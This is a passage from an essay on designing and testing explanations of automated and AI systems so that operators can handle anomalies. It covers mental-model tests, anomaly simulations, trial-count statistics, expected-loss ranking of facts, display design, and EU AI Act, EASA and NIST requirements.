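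High ratings for trust and satisfaction can be a bad sign. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should increase them only when the increase is justified. A designer could test this by giving one group a reliable system and another a deliberately weakened one, with the same type of explanation. If trust rose equally in both groups, the explanation would be persuading people without helping them judge the system. The nursing study scored good and bad AI performance separately, so that an average would not hide this kind of harm.

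### Asking people to predict and explain

A more direct way to test people's mental models is to describe a situation and ask them what the system will do. Hoffman and colleagues recommend also asking how confident people are and why they expect that result. The reasons take longer to analyse, but they can show that a correct prediction rests on a false belief.

The situations should not be examples from the explanation or training, or the test may only measure memory. They should also come in pairs that differ in one important fact. For instance, a driver could predict what the car will do at 90 km/h behind a slower moving vehicle, and then what it will do when that vehicle changes lane and reveals a stationary one. Someone who believes the car brakes for whatever is in front will get the first right and the second wrong. If a designer has already done the paired walk, the error states found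 in it are obvious candidates for test questions.

Another test is to have people explain the system in their own words. Hoffman and colleagues show how to score these explanations by breaking an expert's explanation of cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, such as that the control unit calculates the car's speed. The share of these that also appear in a participant's explanation roughly measures how complete the participant's mental model is.

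That measure needs some adjustment for safety. Someone who gives five of the six propositions scores 83%, whether the missing one concerns a magnet on the drive shaft or something the driver must not do while the system is on. A designer should therefore give a separate score for the facts that matter in an anomaly. The designer should also count false statements separately, since a person can repeat every expert proposition and still believe that the car stops for pedestrians.

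In a "glitch detector" task, people look for errors that researchers have deliberately added to an explanation. The task tests whether people would notice a false statement, but it can't easily show what they would assume about something the explanation omits. To find that out, Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking people to imagine circumstances in which the system might make errors or bad decisions.

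Different tests of how well people understand a system can give different results. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system did not necessarily predict its behaviour better. They also cite Berry and Broadbent, who found that people could control a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding was limited or wrong. A designer who sees operators perform well in normal operation therefore can't assume that their mental models will be adequate in an anomaly.

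Hoffman and colleagues suggest that 10 to 12 representative participants are enough for these mental-model tasks. With 12, there is a 93% chance that at least one will have a misconception that a fifth of operators share, but only a 46% chance if one operator in 20 has it. Groups this size are therefore good for finding common misconceptions but may easily miss rarer ones.

### Simulating an anomaly

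People who predict correctly may still intervene badly, so the designer also needs to watch them handle an anomaly. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful model for scoring such a test. Its 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, each dealt with three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The researchers compared alarm filtering, on-screen procedures and AI support rather than explanations, but their measures would also work for testing explanations.

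In one scenario, the automatic pressure control for a methanol tank failed after 60 seconds, and participants had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. The simulator's records gave several measures of each response:

| Measure | What the researchers recorded |
| --- | --- |
| Reaction time | Time from the fault until the participant switched the nitrogen valve to manual |
| Response time | Time from the fault until the last adjustment of the valve |
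| Recovery time | Time from the fault until the low-pressure alarm cleared |
| Accuracy | How far the participant's setting was from the value in the written procedure |
| Consequence | A rank from 1 (safe) to 5 (the tank implodes) |

Measuring each step of a participant's response separately helps to show where an error occurred, which a single overall score might hide. For example, a participant who quickly switches to manual control and then chooses the wrong setting has noticed the problem but failed at a later step.

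Amazu and colleagues also sorted participants by recovery time, calling the fastest quarter "optimal". This grouping is useful for comparing people but not for deciding whether an explanation is safe, because even a badly misinformed group has a fastest quarter. The consequence rank is better for judging safety because it depends on what happened to the plant, not on how other participants did.

All three of their faults raised alarms, so a test of explanations would also need failures that raise no alarm. For these, researchers must measure response time from the moment the system fails, and count people who never respond as well as those who respond late. The test should also include runs without a fault, because otherwise an explanation that frightened operators into shutting down the plant every time would get a perfect score.

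A silent failure can surprise each participant only once, since Beggiato's drivers became wary after encountering one problem. Freezing the simulator to ask for a prediction may also alert participants to the danger, and asking them to explain the system beforehand may teach them something, so it is better to use different participants for those tests. Even then, people in a simulator probably expect something to go wrong, so a good result may overstate how well operators would do on a quiet night shift.

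### How many trials are enough?

If nobody makes an error in a test, the true error rate may still be above zero. Suppose each trial has the same probability p of an error, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, a designer needs enough trials to make that probability no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

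| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors |
| --- | --- |
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

A run of n trials without an error rules out error rates above about 3/n. About 60 error-free trials are therefore enough to bound the error rate at 5%, but a mental-model study with 12 participants could only bound it at about 22%.

A good explanation can easily fail such a strict test. If an explanation leads one operator in 100 to make an error, the chance that 59 operators all succeed is only 55%. The designer can instead plan a larger test that allows one error, which takes 93 operators for the same 5% bound. The designer has to choose the larger test before starting, because adding operators after an error and then applying the larger test's standard would make it too easy to pass.

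The true error rate is also very uncertain when a test finds some errors. In Gaspar and colleagues' motorcycle situation, two of the 39 better-informed drivers crashed, or about 5%, but their true collision rate could have been as high as 15% at the same level of confidence.

The calculation assumes independent trials, so 60 answers from six people are not equivalent to one answer each from 60 people. Someone who misunderstands a system will tend to make the same mistake repeatedly. For m answers per person and a correlation ρ between one person's answers, the effective number of trials is roughly:

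n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Ten answers from each of six people, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about 11 independent trials. If none of the answers were wrong, the designer could rule out only error rates above about 24%.

The choice of cases matters just as much. In the earlier plant controller example, 50 of the 10,000 recorded hours were abnormal. If a designer picked 60 hours at random for prediction questions, there would be a 74% chance of picking no abnormal hours. Sixty correct answers would then show only that operators understood normal production. To bound the error rate in anomalies at 5%, the designer needs about 60 trials from abnormal hours alone, and about 60 more for each type of anomaly that needs its own bound.

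## Matching the explanation to what is at stake

Few designers can run 60 simulator trials for every type of anomaly, and no display has room for every fact an operator might need, so designers have to decide which facts to prioritize. How often a situation arises is a poor guide on its own.

### Ranking facts by the loss they avoid

A fact is worth roughly the loss that operators avoid by knowing it:

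value per year = f × Δp × H

Here f is how many times a year the situation arises, Δp is how much the fact lowers the chance of a wrong intervention, and H is the harm a wrong intervention does.

Suppose the chemical plant's coolant sensor sticks twice a year. Knowing how to recognise this lowers the chance of a wrong intervention by 0.3, and a wrong intervention costs $200,000. Another fact concerns a routine adjustment that the controller makes 500 times a year. Knowing it lowers the chance of a wrong intervention by 0.01, and that mistake costs $100.

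| Fact | Calculation | Loss avoided per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to recognise a stuck coolant sensor | 2 × 0.3 × $200,000 | $120,000 |
| What the routine adjustment does | 500 × 0.01 × $100 | $500 |

The stuck sensor deserves the better place in the manual, although operators will see the routine adjustment 250 times as often.

A warning can also cause mistakes elsewhere. If reading about stuck sensors makes operators distrust good readings, they may stop the feed needlessly in one of every 100 routine adjustments. At $5,000 each, those stoppages would cost $25,000 a year and reduce the warning's value to $95,000. The full calculation therefore covers every situation s that the fact might affect:

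value per year = Σ fₛ × (pₛ without the fact − pₛ with it) × Hₛ

Facts also overlap, so the designer should recalculate the values of the remaining facts after choosing each one. For example, operators who already know how to check any sensor gain less from a separate warning about the coolant sensor. When space is very tight, it makes sense to divide each fact's value by the number of words it needs.

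The change in probability, Δp, is the hardest term to estimate because it requires an experiment, whereas plant records may give a fair estimate of f and accountants can often estimate H. In Gaspar and colleagues' motorcycle situation, five of 39 less-informed drivers crashed, compared with two of 39 better-informed drivers. The difference is about 0.08, but using that figure in the formula would be a guess, because a rough 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.20 and the drivers were not randomly assigned to the groups.

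Rough guesses are sometimes good enough to rank what an explanation should include. Even if the coolant sensor sticks once every two years, the warning lowers the chance of error by 0.1 and a mistake costs $50,000, the warning is worth $2,500 a year, five times as much as the routine fact. The ranking is much less useful for choosing between warnings about two rare failures, since each warning may plausibly be worth anywhere from a few thousand dollars to a million.

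With AI, the estimates may also go out of date. Hoefer argues in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* that it is harder for people to form accurate mental models of systems built on language models, partly because these systems are more uncertain and change more than traditional software. An update can make one failure rarer and another more common, so last year's ranking of failures can become wrong.

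The formula cannot rank an unforeseen anomaly, because there is no value of f for it. A designer who filled the whole manual by this method would leave no room for knowledge that helps in unfamiliar situations, such as how to put the plant in a safe state or which instruments do not depend on the controller. The designer has to reserve space for these facts, and for failures that could kill people, regardless of the ranking. An average can make a very rare disaster look no worse than many small losses, so it is better to set a maximum acceptable chance of disaster separately.

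### Three levels of criticality

The ranking shows which facts matter most, but an operator also needs them at the right time. The right time depends on criticality, meaning how much harm a wrong or late intervention can do and how little time there is to correct it. Three levels of criticality are enough for most purposes.

| | Low: mistakes are cheap and easy to undo | Medium: serious harm, but minutes or hours to prevent it | High: severe harm within seconds or a few minutes |
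| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | A music recommender | A plant controller during a slow disturbance | Cruise control approaching a stationary vehicle |
| What operators must know beforehand | What the system is for and its commonest errors | Its inputs and limits, how to override it, and how to check a suspect reading | Its limits and the immediate action for each, practised in a simulator where possible |
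| What the display must show continuously | Whether the system is on | Its actual state, the main physical quantities and the time left before a limit | Any change of state that means the operator has to act |
| What the display must show in the anomaly | Usually nothing | What has changed, several possible causes and the system's next action | One alert that names the action |
| What must be available on request | Reasons for a recommendation | Feature attributions, trends and full procedures | Nothing that the operator needs before acting |

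The levels apply to situations, so one product can move between them. Cruise control is less critical in a slow queue than on a motorway. The Asiana crew could have looked something up while cruising over the Pacific, but at 500 feet they had only about half a minute left.

An operator has time to read very little in the high column. Suppose a driver at 120 km/h sees a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead. Braking at 8 m/s² takes about 69 metres, so the driver must start braking within 81 metres, or 2.4 seconds. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, 0.9 seconds remain for reading. The average silent reading speed for English non-fiction is 238 words a minute, or about four a second, according to Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review. The driver therefore has time to read only three words, and it would be safer to spend that time watching the road.

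The plant operator from earlier has ten minutes before the reactor reaches its limit. Noticing the problem takes two minutes, and each attempt to fix it takes three. If the operator reserves time for two attempts, two minutes remain for reading, which is enough for about 480 words at normal speed. With alarms sounding, 200 may be more realistic. A longer explanation would leave no time for a second attempt, so to be worth reading it would have to make the first much more likely to succeed.

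Silent failures are harder to plan for, because the operator gets no signal that an anomaly has begun. Everything the table lists for the anomaly therefore has to move to the rows above it. For a cruise control that ignores stationary vehicles, this means teaching drivers about that limit before they use the system and always showing them whether the car is tracking anything.

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) similarly recommends displaying icons, numbers and pop-up messages for simple, predictable situations, and graphs that are always visible for complex and uncertain ones. This makes sense because a pop-up needs a trigger, and someone has to foresee the problem to write that trigger. The paper adds that people who have to respond quickly must be able to recognise a pattern even more quickly.

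Jalaeian and colleagues drew 14 such rules from a review of 120 articles, then revised them twice using comments from first 8 and then 13 practitioners who had used the rules to assess technologies. These comments help show whether designers can understand and apply the rules, but not whether operators make fewer errors with displays that follow them.

### Choosing the content

Joseph Borders, Gary Klein and Ron Besuijen's Mental Model Matrix is a useful checklist for the content of an explanation. It came from the field study of eight petrochemical panel operators, and ShadowBox Training lists its four parts as how the system works, how it fails, workarounds and confusions. For the invented plant controller, they might contain the following:

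| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| How the system works | It resets the feed valve every control cycle |
| How it fails | A coolant sensor stuck at a high reading makes a hot reactor look safe |
| Workarounds | Switch the controller off before closing the valve by hand |
| Confusions | Operators take a steady feed as a sign that the controller is working, when it may be in standby |

An ordinary manual is least likely to cover operators' confusions, because an engineer can list a system's functions from its design but has to watch operators or read incident reports to find out what they misunderstand. For a new product, the prediction questions and simulator trials described earlier are the obvious way to find these misunderstandings. The matrix is a sensible summary of what experienced operators know, but a study of eight people cannot show that explanations based on it lead to better interventions.

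Google PAIR's *Mental Models*, a guide for designers of AI products, recommends telling people at first use what a product can and can't do, without emphasising the underlying technology. This suits consumer products such as a music recommender. A plant operator also needs to understand the parts of the mechanism that determine which action will work, and to be reminded of limits that rarely come into play.

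The experiments and accidents support several more specific principles, though not equally well.

| Principle | Reason | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teach the limits before first use | Beggiato's drivers became wary of an undisclosed problem only after meeting it | Good for drivers' beliefs and trust, weaker for how fast they react |
| Repeat the rare limits | Drivers tend to forget those they never encounter | Moderate for the forgetting; the benefit of reminders is mostly an inference |
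| Explain the mechanism when people can work out an action from it | Kieras and Bovair found that knowledge of specific connections helped people find procedures | Good for a simple device in a laboratory |
| Show the actual state of the equipment | At Three Mile Island, the light showed only a command | Strong as an account of one misleading display, but one accident cannot measure the benefit |
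| Say when the system is likely to be wrong | Behzad's participants used case-by-case figures sensibly | Moderate, with small gains and no trained operators |
| Point to evidence that the operator can check | Senoner's factory workers and radiologists did better with heatmaps | Good for visible defects; highlighting did not protect Morey's nurses |
| Fill the gaps that people are likely to fill wrongly | Readers draw false conclusions from true explanations | Strong for the problem, but almost no tests of the remedy |

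These principles can conflict. Repeating every rare limit would crowd out the evidence an operator should check. The expected-loss ranking is one way to decide which limits to repeat, and giving the information in stages also helps when the operator has time.

### Saying what the explanation omits

Every explanation should state what it leaves out. A sentence such as "this list is not exhaustive" does not help much, because it gives the operator nothing to look for. People given the shortened fault tree put far too little under "all other problems", even though it was an explicit branch.

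A better statement names the omissions and connects them to an action. For the plant controller, it might read:

"This screen shows the two largest contributions to the risk score, but not whether a sensor has failed. The engineers did not tune the controller for start-up, so run start-up by hand."

This takes 34 words, short enough to read during a slow disturbance. A driver would have to learn the equivalent statement beforehand.

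The designer should separate three things in such a statement. Some limits are known but described elsewhere, and the operator needs to know where to find them. Other conditions have never been tested. There may also be failures that nobody has thought of, and for these the designer can honestly give only the range of conditions tested, such as "tested at 40 to 100% of full production". For a learned system, that range may be the most useful information available.

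The evidence for these statements is thin, and Xuan, Sokol and colleagues' doubts about disclaimers apply here too. The fault-tree experiment suggests that naming a missing cause makes people consider it, but the experiment recorded only estimates. One practical reason to require a statement is that the writer has to compare the explanation with the system. A manual writer at Ford who had to list the known conditions missing from the cruise-control chapter would have found it hard to overlook the speed above which the system ignores stationary vehicles.

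### Displays for events nobody foresaw

A written explanation can cover only what its author thought of. Ecological interface design tries to overcome this limit by showing operators the physical constraints on a plant. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out the approach in *Ecological Interface Design* (1992), especially for events that neither operators nor designers have anticipated. No procedure exists for such an event, but the plant still obeys the laws of physics, and a fault usually breaks some relationship that holds when the equipment is working.

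Designers first describe the plant at several levels, from its purpose, through its flows of mass and energy, down to individual pumps and valves. The display shows these levels together graphically, so an operator can see that a balance has broken at one level and trace the problem down to the component responsible.

Suppose water cools the invented reactor at 50 m³/h and warms by 20 °C on the way through. The heat it removes, in kilowatts, is about:

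heat removed = 1.16 × flow × temperature rise

This gives 1,160 kW. If the reaction also produces 1,160 kW, the reactor's temperature stays level. Suppose the flow sensor then sticks at 70 m³/h while the true flow remains 50. The display calculates that the water is removing 1,624 kW, so the reactor appears to be losing 464 kW more than it produces and should be getting colder. Because its temperature stays level, the operator can tell that one of the readings is wrong or that heat is coming from somewhere else, even if nobody has mentioned a stuck sensor. A feature attribution based on the same reading would present the coolant flow as a reason to keep the feed on.

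In several experiments with a simulated water-heating plant called DURESS, Vicente and his colleagues found that people with an ecological display diagnosed faults better than people whose display showed only the equipment. The participants were not professional plant operators, and the plant was small.

*Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* (Catherine Burns and colleagues, 2008) compared ecological displays with traditional displays and with more modern non-ecological ones, using licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. When operators had no procedures for a scenario, the ecological displays improved their awareness of the situation, mainly while they were detecting the problem. The displays brought no such improvement when procedures were available, and operators using them sometimes did worse on one measure.

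That is the pattern to hope for from a method meant for unanticipated events, and the evidence comes from real operators. But it is evidence about awareness, and pilots and process operators do not always act on what they know.

Ecological displays also need enough instruments. Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson (2004) found that minimal instrumentation could compromise fault diagnosis with such a display. This is to be expected if the display calculates a balance from a few readings and one of them is false.

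The approach is hard to apply to what happens inside a learned system. Heat and mass balances constrain a reactor, but no comparable law determines whether a neural network will recognise a motorcycle. A display can still show the process the AI controls, independently of the AI's own account of it. That would help an operator notice when a decision does not suit the plant, but it would not explain why the AI made that decision.

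### When a better machine beats a better manual

Sometimes the right response to a dangerous omission is to change the system rather than add to the explanation. Machinery designers have long worked this way. The international standard ISO 12100 puts inherently safe design first, then guards and other protective measures, and information for the user last.

The expected-loss formula shows why. Suppose plant operators respond wrongly to a stuck coolant sensor 40% of the time without a warning and 10% of the time with one. A second sensor would cost $20,000 a year and catch 95% of the faults before the controller acted on them.

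| Choice | Expected loss per year | Cost of the sensor | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 2 × 0.4 × $200,000 = $160,000 | | $160,000 |
| Warning only | 2 × 0.1 × $200,000 = $40,000 | | $40,000 |
| Second sensor only | 0.1 × 0.4 × $200,000 = $8,000 | $20,000 | $28,000 |
| Both | 0.1 × 0.1 × $200,000 = $2,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 |

A second sensor reduces the value of the warning from $120,000 a year to $6,000, so other facts may be worth including instead. With two sensors, the explanation should also cover what the controller does when their readings disagree.

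A safe default is another option. The controller could keep the feed off whenever its readings contradict each other, so that an operator who did nothing would do no harm. But every default has drawbacks, such as the needless braking that Ford wanted to avoid with BlueCruise. And although a reactor can often shut down, some systems have no safe default, such as an aircraft, which has to keep flying.

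A third possibility is to make intervention easier. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that designers should give people several ways to change an automated process temporarily, besides an emergency stop. In his example of a self-parking car, a driver who sees small children approaching could pause the manoeuvre until they have passed. To avoid driving on the ground around a tree, the driver could take over the steering for a while, or tell the car to turn back further from the tree this once.

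Herrmann's requirements for such an interface also address several of the errors in the plant example. The interface should show people the relevant part of the process, present or suggest possible interventions, and let people quickly start, finish and sometimes reverse an intervention. A valve control that displayed "manual setting ends in 20 seconds" would give the operator the missing fact when it was needed.

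Interventions in this scheme end automatically after a certain time or event, and people should clearly see that the automation has resumed. Automatic resumption means nobody has to remember to switch the system back on. But it is dangerous if the cause of the anomaly is still present, as it was each time MCAS resumed on Lion Air 610. In highly critical situations, it would be safer for the automation to stay off until the operator restores it.

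Operators with better controls still need explanations. Herrmann points out that the driver of the self-parking car should know whether it is heading for the tree because a camera is dirty or because the software does not recognise the area as off limits. Stopping the car works in both cases, but cleaning the camera helps only in the first. He also suggests that people could learn from interventions. A plant operator with a spare pump ready might test how reliable the warnings are by ignoring one that says the old pump is about to fail. This would give operators some of the feedback they usually lack, though only where a mistake has minor consequences.

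If people have to keep intervening for the same reason, Herrmann thinks it is better to reconfigure or replace the AI. He bases his proposals on earlier literature and worked examples, not on an experiment comparing how well people intervene through different interfaces. The accidents make the general idea plausible, but they do not show which of his options would work best under pressure.

### What the EU AI Act requires

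Two articles of the European Union's AI Act directly concern what operators learn about high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must supply instructions containing "concise, complete, correct and clear" information. "Correct" corresponds to soundness and "complete" to completeness, but the article does not define completeness or specify how instructions can be both complete and concise.

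It does give a minimum list. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its performance limitations, and known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect its accuracy or endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also describe changes the provider has planned and the measures for human oversight. Information that helps explain the system's outputs is required only where applicable.

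These instructions are for deployers, the organisations or people who use the system professionally, so a company can receive good instructions that its operators never see. The European Commission's *Article 14* partly addresses this. It requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, detect and address anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

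Together, the two articles address system limits more directly than mental models. They require providers to disclose limits they know of or could foresee, which would cover a speed above which a system ignores stationary vehicles, but a provider cannot list a failure that nobody has found. Neither article sets a test of whether operators have understood the instructions, or requires a statement of what the instructions omit. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72* reproduces a more ambitious passage from the Act's preamble, which says that deployers should understand how the system works as well as its strengths and limitations. A recital helps to interpret a law but does not create a separate duty.

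These requirements do not apply yet. Most high-risk duties were due in August 2026 or August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

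Articles 13 and 14 do not directly apply to many of the machines in the accidents and driving experiments. The EU need only take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes rules for aviation, and it treats cars similarly. The 2026 regulation also moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

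The same regulation narrows the meaning of "safety component". Its preamble excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or performance optimisation. This could create a gap, because an operator may rely for safety on a function its maker intended as a convenience. Drivers do this when they expect adaptive cruise control to brake for them.

### Aviation guidance and NIST's principles

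The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, comes closer to matching explanations to the situation. In a paper for an Asia-Pacific conference in September 2026, it writes that the level of explanation "should be fit for the safety and operational context" (EASA, 2026). Users need information about the system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. EASA also suggests that regulators ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal operations and whether the validation evidence covers them.

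EASA's 2024 guidance, Issue 02 of its AI concept paper, separates explanations for the people using a system from explanations for developers and for analysis after operations. Its contents list puts the first kind, called operational explainability, under human factors and the second under AI assurance. This division is sensible, since a pilot and an accident investigator need very different amounts of detail. The guidance's definition of explainability also includes giving information at an appropriate time, which a long manual alone cannot do.

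The agency sorts AI by how much it does without a human, from processing information in the background to operating with little or no human intervention. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency's proposed rules would classify systems by their authority and also by their safety impact. Safety impact matters because a system with no authority can still be highly safety-critical. For example, a system that only recommends a manoeuvre may leave the pilot ten seconds to judge whether the recommendation is wrong.

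None of this is settled, binding regulation yet. EASA published its first proposal for detailed AI specifications in November 2025, and a second proposal is supposed to connect them to existing aviation law. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposed issue adds advanced automation where the human is remote or absent.

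In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Jonathon Phillips and colleagues propose voluntary principles for AI systems. The first three are that a system should give reasons for its outputs, that the intended user should be able to understand those reasons, and that the reasons should accurately reflect how the system produced the output. The fourth, knowledge limits, is that the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

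| Source | Status in October 2026 | Completeness | System limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Law, but the high-risk duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Requires "complete" information without defining it | Must cover known and foreseeable circumstances |
| EASA | Guidance and proposed rules | Fits the level of explanation to the context | Users need to know the limitations, and applicants must define the operating conditions |
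| NIST | Voluntary principles | Not one of the four principles | The system should recognise when it is outside them |

NIST's accuracy principle is mainly about soundness, so an explanation could satisfy it while leaving out most of the system. If a system could always follow the knowledge-limits principle, it would stop or warn the operator before they needed to remember a limit. But the principle cannot help with failures that the system does not detect. A car that classifies a stopped lorry as a bridge with high confidence will not warn its driver of low confidence, so the driver needs to have learned beforehand that this can happen.
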